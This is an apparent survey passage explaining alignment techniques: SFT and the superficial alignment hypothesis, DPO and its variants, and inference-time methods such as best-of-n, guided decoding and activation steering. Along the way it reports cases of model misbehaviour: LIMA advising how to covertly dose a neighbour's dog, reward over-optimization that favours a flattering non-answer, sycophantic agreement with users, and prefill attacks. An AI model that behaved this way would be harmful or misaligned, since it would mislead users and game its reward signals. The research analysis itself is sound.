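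Careful curation may have mattered less than the LIMA team thought. In *Long Is More for Alignment*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) simply took the 1,000 longest responses from standard datasets, and models trained on them consistently beat models trained on LIMA's examples. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* went further in support of the hypothesis, getting strong results with prompts alone.

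Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) give the clearest evidence against the strong version in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*. They fine-tuned Llama and Mistral models on growing numbers of examples and scored them on tests with right answers. Formatting errors mostly disappeared after 100 examples, but reasoning kept improving for as long as they added data. They also trained two copies of an 8-billion-parameter model, one on LIMA's 1,000 examples and the other on 1,000 school mathematics problems. The LIMA version solved 14.7% of the test problems and the mathematics version solved 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o was given the prompt from the LIMA study and compared their answers, it preferred the LIMA version 84.4% of the time and the mathematics version 0.24%. That casts doubt on LIMA's own results, which are also based on preferences between answers. However, GPT-4o did prefer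 the more accurate model on questions that needed several steps of factual reasoning.

Part of the disagreement was about what "superficial" means. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) defined superficial knowledge as whatever a model can gain from retraining its output layer alone. A model retrained this way matched the fully aligned model on safety and on avoiding toxic language, but did worse on mathematics and truthfulness.

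*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) measures it as the length of the shortest program that brings a given pre-trained model to a given score, where the program may contain a prompt, training data or new weights. A program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, raised a 32-billion-parameter model to 72.2% on the school mathematics test, and one the size of a photograph raised it to 78.4%. On this definition both sides were partly right, because a little information can raise scores a lot, but the last few points can take far more. For the 3-billion-parameter model SmolLM3, mathematics scores levelled off only when programs reached about 6 gigabytes. After post-training, programs longer than about a kilobyte barely improved the scores. Some of that drop in the length needed may simply be because the post-training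 data included the training sets for these tests.

We can learn little about values from these results, because most of the tests cover mathematics, translation and instruction following. The safety result is the most relevant, and it suggests that a model can learn to avoid harmful answers with a shallow change. A change that is short to describe can also have a large effect. "Respect the choices of competent adults" takes about 40 bytes and would change the answers to a great many questions.

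### From the RLHF optimum to DPO

Plain SFT can't use the information that one answer is worse than another. RLHF can, but only by way of a reward model and reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues removed both by using the RLHF optimum, π* = π_ref exp(r/β) / Z, in reverse. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β ln(π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β ln Z(x)

Z is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley-Terry model takes the difference between two rewards. Writing y_w for the preferred response, y_l for the rejected one and σ(z) for 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), the chance that a rater prefers y_w is

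P(y_w beats y_l) = σ(β ln[π*(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β ln[π*(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)])

This is a prediction about raters that contains only language models. Replacing π* with the model in training and taking the negative logarithm gives the DPO loss:

L_DPO(π) = −average of ln σ(β ln[π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β ln[π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)])

The quantity β ln(π/π_ref) is the implicit reward, the score that the tuned model assigns without stating it. With rewards of 0, 1 and 2 and β = 1, and enough comparisons between the three responses, ideal DPO arrives at the RLHF optimum:

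| | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reference model | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 |
| Ideal DPO, β = 1 | 0.179 | 0.292 | 0.529 |
| Implicit reward, ln(π/π_ref) | −1.03 | −0.03 | 0.97 |
| Implicit reward plus ln Z | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The implicit rewards are all 1.03 too low because DPO doesn't estimate Z, but the gap between A and C is still exactly 2.

Training starts with the model equal to the reference, so every implicit reward is 0 and the model predicts a 50% chance for each side of every pair. Each update raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one, weighted by the probability the implicit rewards currently give to the wrong order. Of every 100 comparisons between A and C, about 88 favour C and 12 favour A. At the optimum, each of the 88 has a weight of 0.12 and each of the 12 has a weight of 0.88, so the opposing updates cancel and the model stops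 changing. Rafailov and colleagues found that without these weights the model could degenerate.

In the DPO paper's experiments, on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO controlled the sentiment of text better than RLHF with PPO and matched or beat it on summaries and single-turn dialogue.

### SimPO, KTO and ORPO

Dozens of variants followed, and three of them show what developers can change in the loss.

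SimPO removes the reference model. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, noticed that DPO trains the ratio of two models' probabilities, but only one of those models writes the answers. A preferred response can gain on a rejected one and still be less likely. For example, if C's reward exceeded A's by only 0.5, ideal DPO would raise the odds of C against A from 0.40 to 0.66, and A would remain the more common answer. In their experiments, DPO-trained models gave the preferred response the higher average log-probability per token in only about half of the training pairs. SimPO uses that average as its reward, where |y| is the number of tokens in a response:

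L_SimPO(π) = −average of ln σ((β/|y_w|) ln π(y_w | x) − (β/|y_l|) ln π(y_l | x) − γ)

Dividing by length keeps training from inflating the probability of long responses. The margin γ sets the minimum amount by which the preferred response's score should exceed the other's. Because SimPO has no reference model, nothing in its loss preserves the original proportions. If the three care-home answers were equally long, γ were 0 and β/|y| were 1, ideal SimPO would give them probabilities of 9%, 24% and 67%, whatever their original probabilities. Meng and colleagues rely on a low learning rate and varied data to limit the model's drift, and they measured little.

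KTO changes the data. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, wanted to learn from single responses marked as good or bad, like the thumbs-up and thumbs-down that chatbot users leave. They took the shape of the loss from prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people judge gains and losses against a reference point. With r for ln(π/π_ref), the two cases, as *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) sets them out, are

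loss for a good response = λ_D × [1 − σ(β(r − z₀))]

loss for a bad response = λ_U × [1 − σ(β(z₀ − r))]

The reference point z₀ is the model's KL divergence from the reference model, so a response counts as a gain only if its probability has risen more than is typical. The weights λ_D and λ_U let developers correct for having far more of one label than the other. Ethayarajh and colleagues matched DPO's performance with up to 90% fewer good examples.

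ORPO merges the two stages. Its loss is the ordinary SFT loss on the preferred response plus a penalty for ranking the pair wrongly, with no reference model:

L_ORPO(π) = −average of {ln p(y_w) + λ ln σ(ln odds(y_w) − ln odds(y_l))}

Here p is the average probability per token (a geometric mean) and the odds are p/(1 − p). *ORPO* (2024) explains that probability ratios would suppress rejected responses too harshly in a model that is still learning the task. Probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 have a ratio of 1.5 but an odds ratio of 2.25, so with odds ratios a smaller change in probability produces the same gap.

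Meng and colleagues compared the methods on two 7-billion-parameter Mistral models. In the "base" setup they did the supervised fine-tuning themselves on public data, and in the "instruct" setup they started from Mistral's finished chat model. The figures are win rates against versions of GPT-4, judged by GPT-4 Turbo. The AlpacaEval 2 figures are adjusted for answer length.

| Method | Training data | Reference model | AlpacaEval 2, base / instruct | Arena-Hard, base / instruct |
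| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting model | Example answers | No | 8.4% / 17.1% | 1.3% / 12.6% |
| DPO | Pairs | Yes | 15.1% / 26.8% | 10.4% / 16.3% |
| KTO | Single labels | Yes | 13.1% / 24.5% | 5.6% / 17.9% |
| ORPO | Pairs | No | 14.7% / 24.5% | 7.0% / 20.8% |
| SimPO | Pairs | No | 21.5% / 32.1% | 16.6% / 21.0% |

SimPO has the highest score in all four columns, but its inventors ran the comparison, and the methods scored almost the same on a third benchmark, MT-Bench. The order of the others depends on the test. Ethayarajh and colleagues found KTO equal to or better than DPO in models with 1 to 30 billion parameters, but concluded that no single loss is best everywhere. All these benchmarks measure general helpfulness, so they don't show which loss best instils a particular value.

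### Whether DPO belongs with SFT or with RLHF

Wang and colleagues classify DPO as SFT because it trains the policy directly on responses, though they acknowledge that it models preferences and contains an implicit reward. Xiao and Zhu also describe it as a supervised style of learning. Li and Liu discuss it alongside methods that maximise a reward while staying close to a reference model, which is the RLHF objective. *Learning to Align, Aligning to Learn* (Wang, Yue and colleagues, 2025) puts it in a third category, "alignment without reward modeling".

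Ethayarajh and colleagues define a class of "human-aware" losses, which score a response by how far its implicit reward exceeds a reference point, and prove that DPO and PPO's clipped loss both belong to it. One consequence is that whenever a model equals its reference, DPO's loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. The SFT loss has no such fixed value (it was 1.40 for the care-home reference model), so SFT falls outside the class.

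The case for SFT has another weakness. Wang and colleagues' general formula for the SFT family rewards a high log-probability for the preferred response, ln π(y_w), and a low one for the rejected response, ln π(y_l), with no weights. This formula has no optimum, because the score keeps rising as the rejected response's probability approaches zero. It is also essentially the unweighted version of DPO that Rafailov and colleagues found could ruin a model. DPO works because it includes weights, which come from its derivation from RLHF.

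However, DPO trains the way SFT does, on a fixed dataset and without the model generating any text. Ethayarajh and colleagues tested how much this matters by running PPO's loss on a fixed dataset, with a reward of +1 for every preferred response and −1 for every rejected one. This setup performed as well as DPO on every model except the largest, which had 30 billion parameters. The practical difference between DPO and RLHF may therefore come more from whether the model learns from text it generates during training than from the loss.

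Whether DPO counts as SFT or RLHF affects how to read claims about either family. Wang and colleagues' complaint that SFT learns no explicit reward is only half true of DPO, since anyone with the trained model and the reference model can compute the implicit reward of any response. DPO also shares RLHF's Bradley-Terry assumption and its single reward scale for all raters, so objections that RLHF poorly represents people who disagree with each other apply to DPO too. If an experiment finds that values change during SFT but hardly at all during DPO, it supports opposite conclusions about "the SFT family" depending on whether DPO is included. It is safer to treat DPO separately, as a method with RLHF's objective and SFT's training procedure.

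DPO's results also fall between those of SFT and PPO. The 2025 study by Wang, Yue and colleagues tested a new method on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. On average, the new method beat SFT by 58%, DPO by 18%, PPO by 8% and GRPO by 5%, which puts DPO closer to PPO than to SFT. However, a reward model did the scoring, which may favour methods that train on a reward.

### Where copying and comparing fail

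SFT teaches a model little about situations that its examples leave out. Only 13 of LIMA's 1,000 examples showed how to handle a harmful request. LIMA responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent, and it did worst when that intent was implicit. In one prompt, a user wanted to slip something that would "look natural" into the food of a neighbour's noisy dog, and LIMA recommended an antihistamine and explained how to use it.

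SFT reproduces errors in its examples in proportion to how often they occur. If 5% of demonstrators answered the care-home question with response D, the long, flattering letter that never addresses it, ideal SFT would produce D 5% of the time. A single error can have a much larger effect in RLHF, where one wrong reward was enough to make D the most common answer at β = 0.5.

Plain SFT also gives the model no information about its own mistakes. The loss depends only on the probability of the demonstrated answer, so it is the same whether the remaining probability goes to a harmless paraphrase or to dangerous advice. Zhou and colleagues saw a related problem with LIMA, whose answers kept improving in training after its predictions of held-out text had begun to get worse, so they chose the final version by looking at its answers to 50 separate prompts. Another problem is that the model learns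 to continue the demonstrators' text, but in use it has to continue its own, including any bad start. Some methods add the missing information. Chain of Hindsight trains a model on responses labelled "Good" and "Bad", then prompts it for a "Good" one. Second Thoughts trains a model to recover from a harmful beginning by editing it.

DPO does learn from bad answers, but only from those in its dataset. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the KL constraint as implicit in the loss, through the reference model, but this constraint is weaker than the KL penalty in RLHF. A model could give A, B and C probabilities of 1.8%, 2.9% and 5.3% and write the flattering letter D the other 90% of the time. The ratios between A, B and C would be the same as in the ideal model, so if D appeared in no pair, the DPO loss would be the same too. In RLHF with β = 1, the KL penalty on D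 alone would be about 6, three times the largest reward in the example. Real models rarely drift this far, because training changes related responses together and developers stop early, but the DPO loss doesn't prevent it.

Most pairs also appear only once in a fixed dataset. C then beats A in every recorded comparison, so training keeps widening the gap between their implicit rewards, as happens when a reward model learns from labels of 0 and 1. A variant called IPO avoids this by training the gap towards a set value instead of making it as large as possible.

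The usual remedy for stale pairs is to collect new ones from the model being trained. In their instruct setup, Meng and colleagues had the starting model write five responses to each prompt and used a separate ranking model to pick the best and worst as a pair. A stronger ranking model gave significantly better results. Collecting pairs this way makes the data fit the model, but it brings back the kind of learned ranking model that DPO was supposed to make unnecessary, along with its errors.

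## Inference-time alignment: prompts, sampling and steering without retraining

Inference-time methods don't change a model's weights, so a developer can apply them to a model that another company trained and remove them the same day. These methods use five main mechanisms.

| Mechanism | What goes in | What it changes | What comes out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompting | Principles, instructions or examples | The text the model reads before answering | One answer |
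| Best-of-n | A reward model and a number n | Which finished answer reaches the user | The highest-scoring of n answers |
| Guided decoding | A score for each possible next token | The probabilities of the next token | One answer, adjusted as the model writes it |
| Activation steering | A direction, which is a list of numbers | The model's internal activations | One answer from the altered state |
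| Draft correction | A finished draft and a corrector | The text of the draft | A rewritten answer |

*A Survey on Training-free Alignment of Large Language Models* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2025) sorts these methods by whether they act before, during or after decoding, the process of turning probabilities into text. The methods also differ in how much access to the model they require. Anyone who can send text to a model can write a prompt, and best-of-n and draft correction need only finished answers. Guided decoding usually needs the model's token probabilities, and steering needs its internal state, which companies with closed models rarely expose. "Training-free" means only that the language model itself isn't retrained, since best-of-n and most guided decoding need a trained reward model.

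### Principles and examples in the prompt

A prompt puts some text p ahead of the user's question, so the model samples from π(y | p, x) instead of π(y | x). For the care-home question, p might be "Set out the case for each side and leave the decision to the family." That should raise the probability of response C above its original 20%. Prompting has no reward or β from which to calculate the new probability, so developers have to sample answers and read them to estimate it.

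A prompt can steer a model with examples as well as instructions. URIAL, the method in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, gives a pre-trained model three example exchanges and one system prompt (standing instructions that come before the conversation). According to Pan and colleagues, this performs about as well as fine-tuning and takes far fewer resources. Other methods tailor the prompt to each query. OPO looks up the norms that apply at a given time and place and adds them to the prompt, while P-Aligner rewrites the user's request to fit fixed principles before the model sees it.

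All of this depends on the model complying. It receives both the developer's principle and the user's words as text, and how much weight it gives each depends on its earlier training. A model that has learned to agree with users may present both sides only until the user insists on one. Pan and colleagues also warn that prompts generalise poorly to cases that their few examples or handwritten instructions don't cover. They list short context windows as another limit, citing a Llama 2 model that could read only 4,096 tokens, but newer models can read far more.

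### Best-of-n and its exact probabilities

Best-of-n samples n answers from the reference model, scores each with a reward model and returns the one with the highest score. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, derive the probability of each result. Let F(y) be the chance that a single sample scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) the chance that it scores lower. If no two answers have the same reward, then

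π_n(y) = F(y)ⁿ − F⁻(y)ⁿ

because y wins exactly when no sample scores above it and at least one sample is y itself.

With rewards of 0, 1 and 2 for responses A, B and C, best-of-4 returns A only if all four samples are A, which has a probability of 0.5⁴, or 0.063. It returns A or B if none of the samples is C, which has a probability of 0.8⁴, or 0.410. The probability of returning B is therefore 0.347, and the probability of returning C is 0.590.

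| | A | B | C | Average reward | KL from reference | ln n − (n − 1)/n |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reference model (n = 1) | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 0.70 | 0 | 0 |
| Best-of-2 | 0.250 | 0.390 | 0.360 | 1.11 | 0.14 | 0.19 |
| Best-of-4 | 0.063 | 0.347 | 0.590 | 1.53 | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| Best-of-16 | 0.000 | 0.028 | 0.972 | 1.97 | 1.47 | 1.84 |
| RLHF optimum, β = 0.72 | 0.102 | 0.245 | 0.654 | 1.55 | 0.56 | |

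Beirami and colleagues prove that the formula in the last column gives an upper bound on the KL divergence, though many papers, including the one by Gao and colleagues on over-optimization, used it as the exact value. In this example, the formula grows without limit, but the KL divergence can never exceed ln(1/0.2), or 1.61, its value if the system always returned C. The formula is nearly exact when the model is unlikely to write the same answer twice, as is usual with long texts.

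The bottom row shows the RLHF optimum with β set to give the same KL divergence from the reference model as best-of-4. No distribution at that divergence has a higher average reward, and best-of-4 comes within about 0.02 of that maximum without any training. Beirami and colleagues cite experiments in which best-of-n did better than reinforcement learning at the same KL divergence, which is possible because real training only approximates the optimum.

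Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores. If C's reward were 200, best-of-4 would still return it 59% of the time, while the RLHF optimum would give it practically all the probability. Best-of-n also multiplies an answer's probability by at most n, which gives some protection against a bad reward model. Response D, the overrated flattering letter, took 62% of the probability in the RLHF optimum at β = 0.5. Best-of-4 returns it only 0.4% of the time, about four times as often as the reference model does.

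The same limit applies to good answers. If only one answer in a thousand is good, best-of-4 finds a good one 0.4% of the time, even with a perfect reward model. If the reference model never writes a good answer, no number of samples will help. Each further sample also brings a smaller gain. Beirami and colleagues prove that best-of-n can't beat the reference model in more than n/(n + 1) of comparisons, which is 80% for four samples and 94% for sixteen. In the care-home example, best-of-4 wins 77%, counting each tie as half a win.

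### Guiding each token

Best-of-n discovers that an answer is bad only after the model has finished writing it. Guided decoding intervenes earlier, by scoring every candidate for the next token. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, give the general rule as

score(token) = log π_ref(token | x, text so far) + w × r(x, text so far + token)

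The decoder then turns the scores into probabilities proportional to π_ref × exp(w × r). This distribution has the same form as the RLHF optimum, applied one token at a time, with w in place of 1/β.

The rule's weak point is r, because it has to score an unfinished answer and most reward models were trained on comparisons between whole answers. The rule needs a score for where a fragment is likely to lead. Suppose 60% of the reference model's answers to the care-home question open with "Your mother" and 40% with "Her safety". Five sixths of the "Your mother" answers are A, and three quarters of the "Her safety" answers are B. The rest are C, so the overall shares are still 50% A, 30% B and 20% C. The table shows how often each opening would appear under different ways of scoring it, with w and β both set to 1.

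| Score for the opening | "Your mother" | "Her safety" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 60% | 40% |
| Exact calculation for the RLHF optimum | 44% | 56% |
| Average reward of the answers that follow | 37% | 63% |
| Whole-answer reward model, giving the fragments 1.0 and 0.2 | 77% | 23% |

The exact calculation adds up π_ref × exp(r/β) over every possible ending, which gives 1.24 for the first opening and 1.55 for the second. Nobody can compute that sum for a real model. The average future reward is easier to estimate and favors the same opening. In the last row, a hypothetical reward model scores finished answers perfectly but gives "Your mother" a high score because it sounds respectful. Steering by that score makes the worse opening more common.

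Chittepu and colleagues tested three token-level methods that differ in this respect. ARGS scores fragments with a reward model trained on whole answers. PARGS trains a reward model on fragments, but gives each one the label of the full answer it came from, even though a good opening can lead to a bad answer. CD-Q trains a model to predict the average future reward. CD-Q did best on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, but when separate reward models did the scoring, all three methods produced answers that were less harmful but also less helpful than those of the fine-tuned model they started from.

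The score can also come from a pair of language models. *Alignment-Aware Decoding* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) compares a model before and after DPO, scoring each token by ln(π_DPO/π_SFT), which is DPO's implicit reward for a single token without the factor β. Choosing the token with the highest ratio removes a bias that the DPO model inherits from the SFT model. For example, if answer A was more common before DPO and answer C's reward is only slightly higher, ideal DPO leaves A more common, but C has the higher ratio. Ratios are unreliable for rare tokens, since a token whose probability rises from one in a million to one in a hundred thousand has a ratio of 10. The method therefore considers only tokens whose probability under the DPO model is at least a set fraction of the most likely token's.

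The team compared their method with best-of-2, which uses about as much compute because their method has to run two models. Across four models and six datasets, their method won between 59% and 95% of the comparisons. However, the team used a reward model to judge the outputs, which may favour a method that optimises for reward this directly, and best-of-2 is a weak baseline.

### Adding a direction to the activations

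As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers for every token, called activations. Steering adds a second list to them:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the activation at a chosen layer, v is the direction and α sets the strength. Developers commonly find v by running the model on two contrasting sets of texts and subtracting one set's average activation from the other's. For the care-home question, one set might put personal independence first and the other physical safety. If activations had only two numbers, and the averages were (2, 1) for independence and (0, 1.5) for safety, v would be (2, −0.5). If α were 0.5, steering would move an activation of (1, 1) to (2, 0.75), and the model would continue its calculation from there.

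The effect depends on where the direction is added. Adding it at the very end of the network comes close to adding a fixed amount to each token's score, whatever the conversation is about. If it is added at an earlier layer, the remaining layers combine it with everything else they process, so the same direction can make different words more likely in different contexts. This makes steering more flexible but its side effects harder to predict. Developers can't tell from the strength α how far the answers will move, and too large a value can make the text incoherent.

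Steering and prompting can overlap. In Pan and colleagues' PICA method, the model begins its answer with examples in the prompt, and the system extracts a vector that captures their effect. The system then removes the examples and adds the vector instead, so the model doesn't have to process them for the rest of the answer. Lin and Zhang (2026), in *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment*, mention adaptive steering methods that intervene only when a small classifier detects a likely error from the model's activations.

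### Correcting a finished draft

A corrector takes the question and a draft and writes a new answer. If K(y′ | x, y) is the probability that it turns draft y into answer y′, the user receives y′ with probability

π′(y′ | x) = Σ π_ref(y | x) K(y′ | x, y)

with the sum running over all drafts. Suppose the corrector turns 60% of A drafts and half of B drafts into C and leaves the rest alone. The probabilities change from 50%, 30% and 20% to 20%, 15% and 65%.

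Unlike sampling, correction can return answers that the reference model would never write. If the reference model wrote only A and B, best-of-n could never return C, but this corrector would still return it in more than half of cases. The result depends on the corrector's values as well as the original model's. The two can be the same model, as in the first stage of Constitutional AI, except that here the user receives the revision and no training follows. Like prompting, self-correction relies on the model following its instructions.

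Pan and colleagues also describe RAIN, in which a model evaluates its own text as it writes and goes back when the evaluation is poor. The simplest post-processing is a filter that replaces unacceptable drafts with a refusal. Rewriting the full draft takes roughly twice as long as producing a single answer, and the user sees nothing until the draft is finished.

### Getting better answers from the same computation

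Several recent methods try to use fewer samples or get more from each one. *Adaptive Blockwise Search*, by Quamar, Areeb and colleagues (2025), introduces AdaSearch, which builds an answer in blocks, samples several candidates for each block and keeps the one with the highest reward. AdaSearch takes more samples for the early blocks. With 12 samples for four blocks, for instance, it might take 6, 3, 2 and 1 instead of 3 each. The first block of an answer to the care-home question may already commit the answer to A or B. Across 50 prompts, the team found that candidates' reward scores varied nearly 46% less in the second block than in the first, and over 75% less by the fourth.

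The team tested AdaSearch against best-of-30 with the same computation, using eight models and four tasks. GPT-4.1 judged both against the models' ordinary answers, and AdaSearch had the higher win rate in 31 of the 32 combinations. For Llama 3.1 8B on prompts about helpfulness and harmlessness, AdaSearch won 78% of the time and best-of-30 won 69%. The largest gap was on school mathematics with Mistral 7B, at 77% to 54%. When the team applied the same idea to beam search, which keeps several partial answers going at once, favouring early blocks beat an even division by 2 to 5 points. However, AdaSearch has to score unfinished answers, and these partial scores predicted the final score least well in the first block, where it spends most of its samples.

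Gradient-guided optimization is meant to find answers that the model would rarely write unaided. Lin and Zhang monitor the entropy of the next-token distribution, and when it passes a threshold, they use the reward model's gradient to estimate which token would raise the reward most. They insert that token and let the model continue to the next uncertain point. They repeat this several times for each segment and keep the version with the highest reward. The table gives their results for Llama 3.1 8B. In the attack test, the attacker wrote the beginning of a harmful answer for the model to continue.

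| | Ordinary answers | Best-of-64 | Gradient-guided |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Successful attacks | 54.0% | 34.3% | 26.2% |
| Harmless requests refused | 6.0% | 0.4% | 3.6% |
| Helpfulness, scored by Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.03 | 8.67 | 8.75 |
| Accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning | 44.1% | 52.5% | 54.0% |
| Minutes for 100 helpfulness prompts | | 201 | 252 |
| Minutes for 100 MMLU-Pro questions | | 1,293 | 367 |

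The gradient seems to account for much of the safety improvement, since attacks succeeded 38% of the time when the team sampled segments without it. The advantage nearly disappeared with a 3-billion-parameter model and a weaker reward model, when attacks succeeded 59.4% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the next best method. On long answers, the method improves running time more clearly than accuracy.

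A single reward hides the trade-off between helpfulness and harm. In Lagrangian reward augmentation (LARA), Chittepu and colleagues use a separate cost model c for harm and score answers by r − λc, where r is the reward. They choose λ on a small set of prompts so that the average cost stays within a set limit. Raising λ never raises the expected cost at the corresponding RLHF optimum, so a binary search finds the right value.

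Suppose the cost model gives B a cost of 2 for overriding the mother's wishes and gives A and C a cost of 0. With λ at 0.6, B's score falls from 1 to −0.2, which puts it below A. Best-of-4 then returns B less than 1% of the time, A 40% and C still 59%. The guarantee on average cost strictly holds only for the RLHF optimum, which best-of-n approximates, but the calibrated λ kept best-of-n within the limit in the team's experiments.

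On Llama 3.2 3B, best-of-n with LARA gave more helpful answers than SafeDPO, a fine-tuning method, and was about as harmless. Safe-RLHF, which trains the model on a reward and a cost together, had the best balance overall. Reward and cost models scored the answers in these comparisons. When GPT-4o-mini was the judge, changing λ hardly affected best-of-n's ratings. Chittepu and colleagues think GPT-4o-mini did not distinguish helpfulness from harmlessness, because its ratings of the two had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the reward and cost models. That is plausible, but the reward and cost models are also more similar to the models that selected the answers, so they may exaggerate the effect of λ. Calibration takes little computation, but the system still has to generate n answers to every query.

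### Over-optimization without training

With an imperfect reward model, every additional sample is another chance to find an answer that the model scores too highly. Best-of-n returns the flattering letter D 0.4% of the time with 4 samples, 6% with 64 and 63% with 1,000. Lin and Zhang saw the same pattern on MMLU-Pro, where the reward kept rising as they increased best-of-n from 2 samples to 48, but accuracy peaked and then fell.

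*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, by Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), proves that some of this loss is unavoidable. The size of the loss depends on how well the reference model covers the answers we want, which they measure with

C* = average of π*(y)/π_ref(y) under π*

where π* is the policy we would like to match. A higher number means worse coverage. For a policy that always gives response C, it is 1/0.2, or 5, and for one that always gives an answer the reference model writes once in a thousand times, it is 1,000. Let ε² be the reward model's mean squared error on the reference model's answers. For any inference-time method and any C* of at least 16 that the reference model allows, there is a case in which the method's true reward falls short of π* by at least

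¼ √(C* × ε²)

If ε² is 0.01, the shortfall is 0.1 when C* is 16 and 0.79 when it is 1,000. These are worst-case figures, but drawing more samples can't reduce them, because the formula doesn't include the number of samples. The error ε² can also look small even when the reward model badly misjudges a rare response. If D's true reward is 0, scoring it at 5 adds only 0.025 to the mean squared error, because the reference model rarely writes D.

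Best-of-n can match the best possible guarantee only if the reference model covers good answers in a strict sense and n is well chosen. Beyond a critical n, it gets worse. Huang and colleagues propose InferenceTimePessimism, which accepts or rejects samples to penalise the χ² divergence instead of the KL divergence. KL averages the logarithm of the probability ratio, while χ² averages the ratio itself and subtracts 1. Raising the probability of answer D from 0.1% to 62% multiplies it by 620, but the logarithm of 620 is only 6.4, so χ² penalises promoting a rare answer far more heavily. They prove that extra samples don't harm this method, and on school mathematics problems its accuracy held steady while best-of-n's declined. Developers still have to choose the strength of the penalty.

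Another approach is to reshape the reward within fixed limits. In *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) consider a user who prefers politically neutral answers and a model that gives a left-leaning answer 90% of the time and a neutral one 10%. With a reward of 1 for the left-leaning answer, 2 for the neutral one and β = 1, the RLHF optimum still gives the left-leaning answer 77% of the time. Changing the rewards to 0 and 3 reduces that to 31%. They prove that if rewards must stay between 0 and some maximum, the best choice for the user is to give the maximum to every answer above a threshold and 0 to every answer below it, with a separate threshold for each prompt.

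For the care-home question with β = 1 and a maximum of 2, this gives C a reward of 2 and A and B a reward of 0. C's probability rises from 53% under the original rewards to 65%. Lowering β to 0.8 instead would move the model about as far from the reference as the limit on rewards does, and would give a slightly higher average reward (1.49 instead of 1.43). But it would also give the flattering letter a probability of more than 11%, while the limit would keep it at about 0.3%. In this example, the method's advantage is therefore that it protects against large errors, but it no longer distinguishes between A and B. In the team's experiments, GPT-4 rated answers with the shaped reward at least as good as the baselines' more than 66% of the time.

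### Learning to select when the reward is unknown

All the methods above that use a reward take the reward model as given. Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards*, ask when a system can learn to select good answers from labelled examples alone. In their setting every answer is either good or bad, and the reference model writes a good one with probability at least γ. Each training prompt comes with k labelled answers. The system then sees k new answers to a new prompt and has to pick a good one. At least one will be good with probability 1 − ε if

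k ≥ (1/γ) ln(1/ε)

If only C counts as good, γ is 0.2, so 15 samples are enough for a 95% chance.

Whether the system can learn to pick it depends on which reward functions are possible. Take d pairs of answers, where both answers in a pair respond to the same prompt, and choose one answer from every pair. Suppose that for each of the 2^d ways of choosing, some possible reward function labels all the chosen answers good and all the others bad. Labels for some of these pairs give no information about the rest. The alignment dimension is the largest d for which such a set of pairs exists, and Hanneke and colleagues prove that learning is possible if and only if it is finite. If there are only two possible functions, one that always favours the mother's independence and one that always favours her safety, the dimension is at most 1, and a single informative label is enough to determine which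 answers are good for every other prompt.

They also prove that learning which answers are good and then selecting one can fail even when the problem is learnable. For example, suppose answers range from mild to blunt, and for each prompt every answer up to some unknown cut-off is good. Picking the mildest candidate works whenever any candidate is good. But a system that first learns to label individual answers as good or bad has to guess the cut-off for each new prompt, and it can mislabel half of the model's answers on average. The proof covers only learned rewards with two values. It doesn't rule out ordinary reward models, since a score that ranked answers by mildness would succeed here, and the general question for them is open.

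The procedure that does work learns to compare two answers, then runs a tournament among the candidates and gives the user the answer with the most wins. Fifteen candidates require 105 comparisons. If 3 of the 15 are good and the system gets every comparison between a good and a bad answer right, each good answer beats all 12 bad ones, while a bad answer can beat at most 11, so the winner is always good. The number of training prompts needed grows roughly with k²d/ε. The theory assumes that the true reward function is among the possible ones and that the labels contain no errors. It doesn't yet cover the preference pairs that developers usually collect.

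### Cost per query and training for the sampler

Training takes a lot of computation once, while most inference-time methods add computation to every query. Best-of-4, for example, generates four answers and discards three. Guided decoding can be slower still when it calls a reward model for every token. In Lin and Zhang's tests, ARGS took 1,455 minutes to answer 100 MMLU-Pro questions, longer than best-of-64. Prompts only add text for the model to read, and steering adds very little computation. The case for training grows stronger as a system handles more queries with the same target.

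Developers can replace repeated sampling at inference time with extra training by fine-tuning a model on the answers that best-of-n selects, as Meta did with Llama 2. After ideal SFT on best-of-4 answers to the care-home question, the model would give C 59% of the time from a single sample.

*InfAlign* instead trains a model for the sampler it will be used with. Ordinary RLHF optimises the average reward of one sample, but if the system uses best-of-4, only the reward of the best of four samples matters. Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025) prove that for any inference-time procedure, the best policy to train is the solution to an ordinary RLHF problem with a transformed reward. They measure success by how often the trained model beats the reference model when both use the procedure, minus the usual KL penalty.

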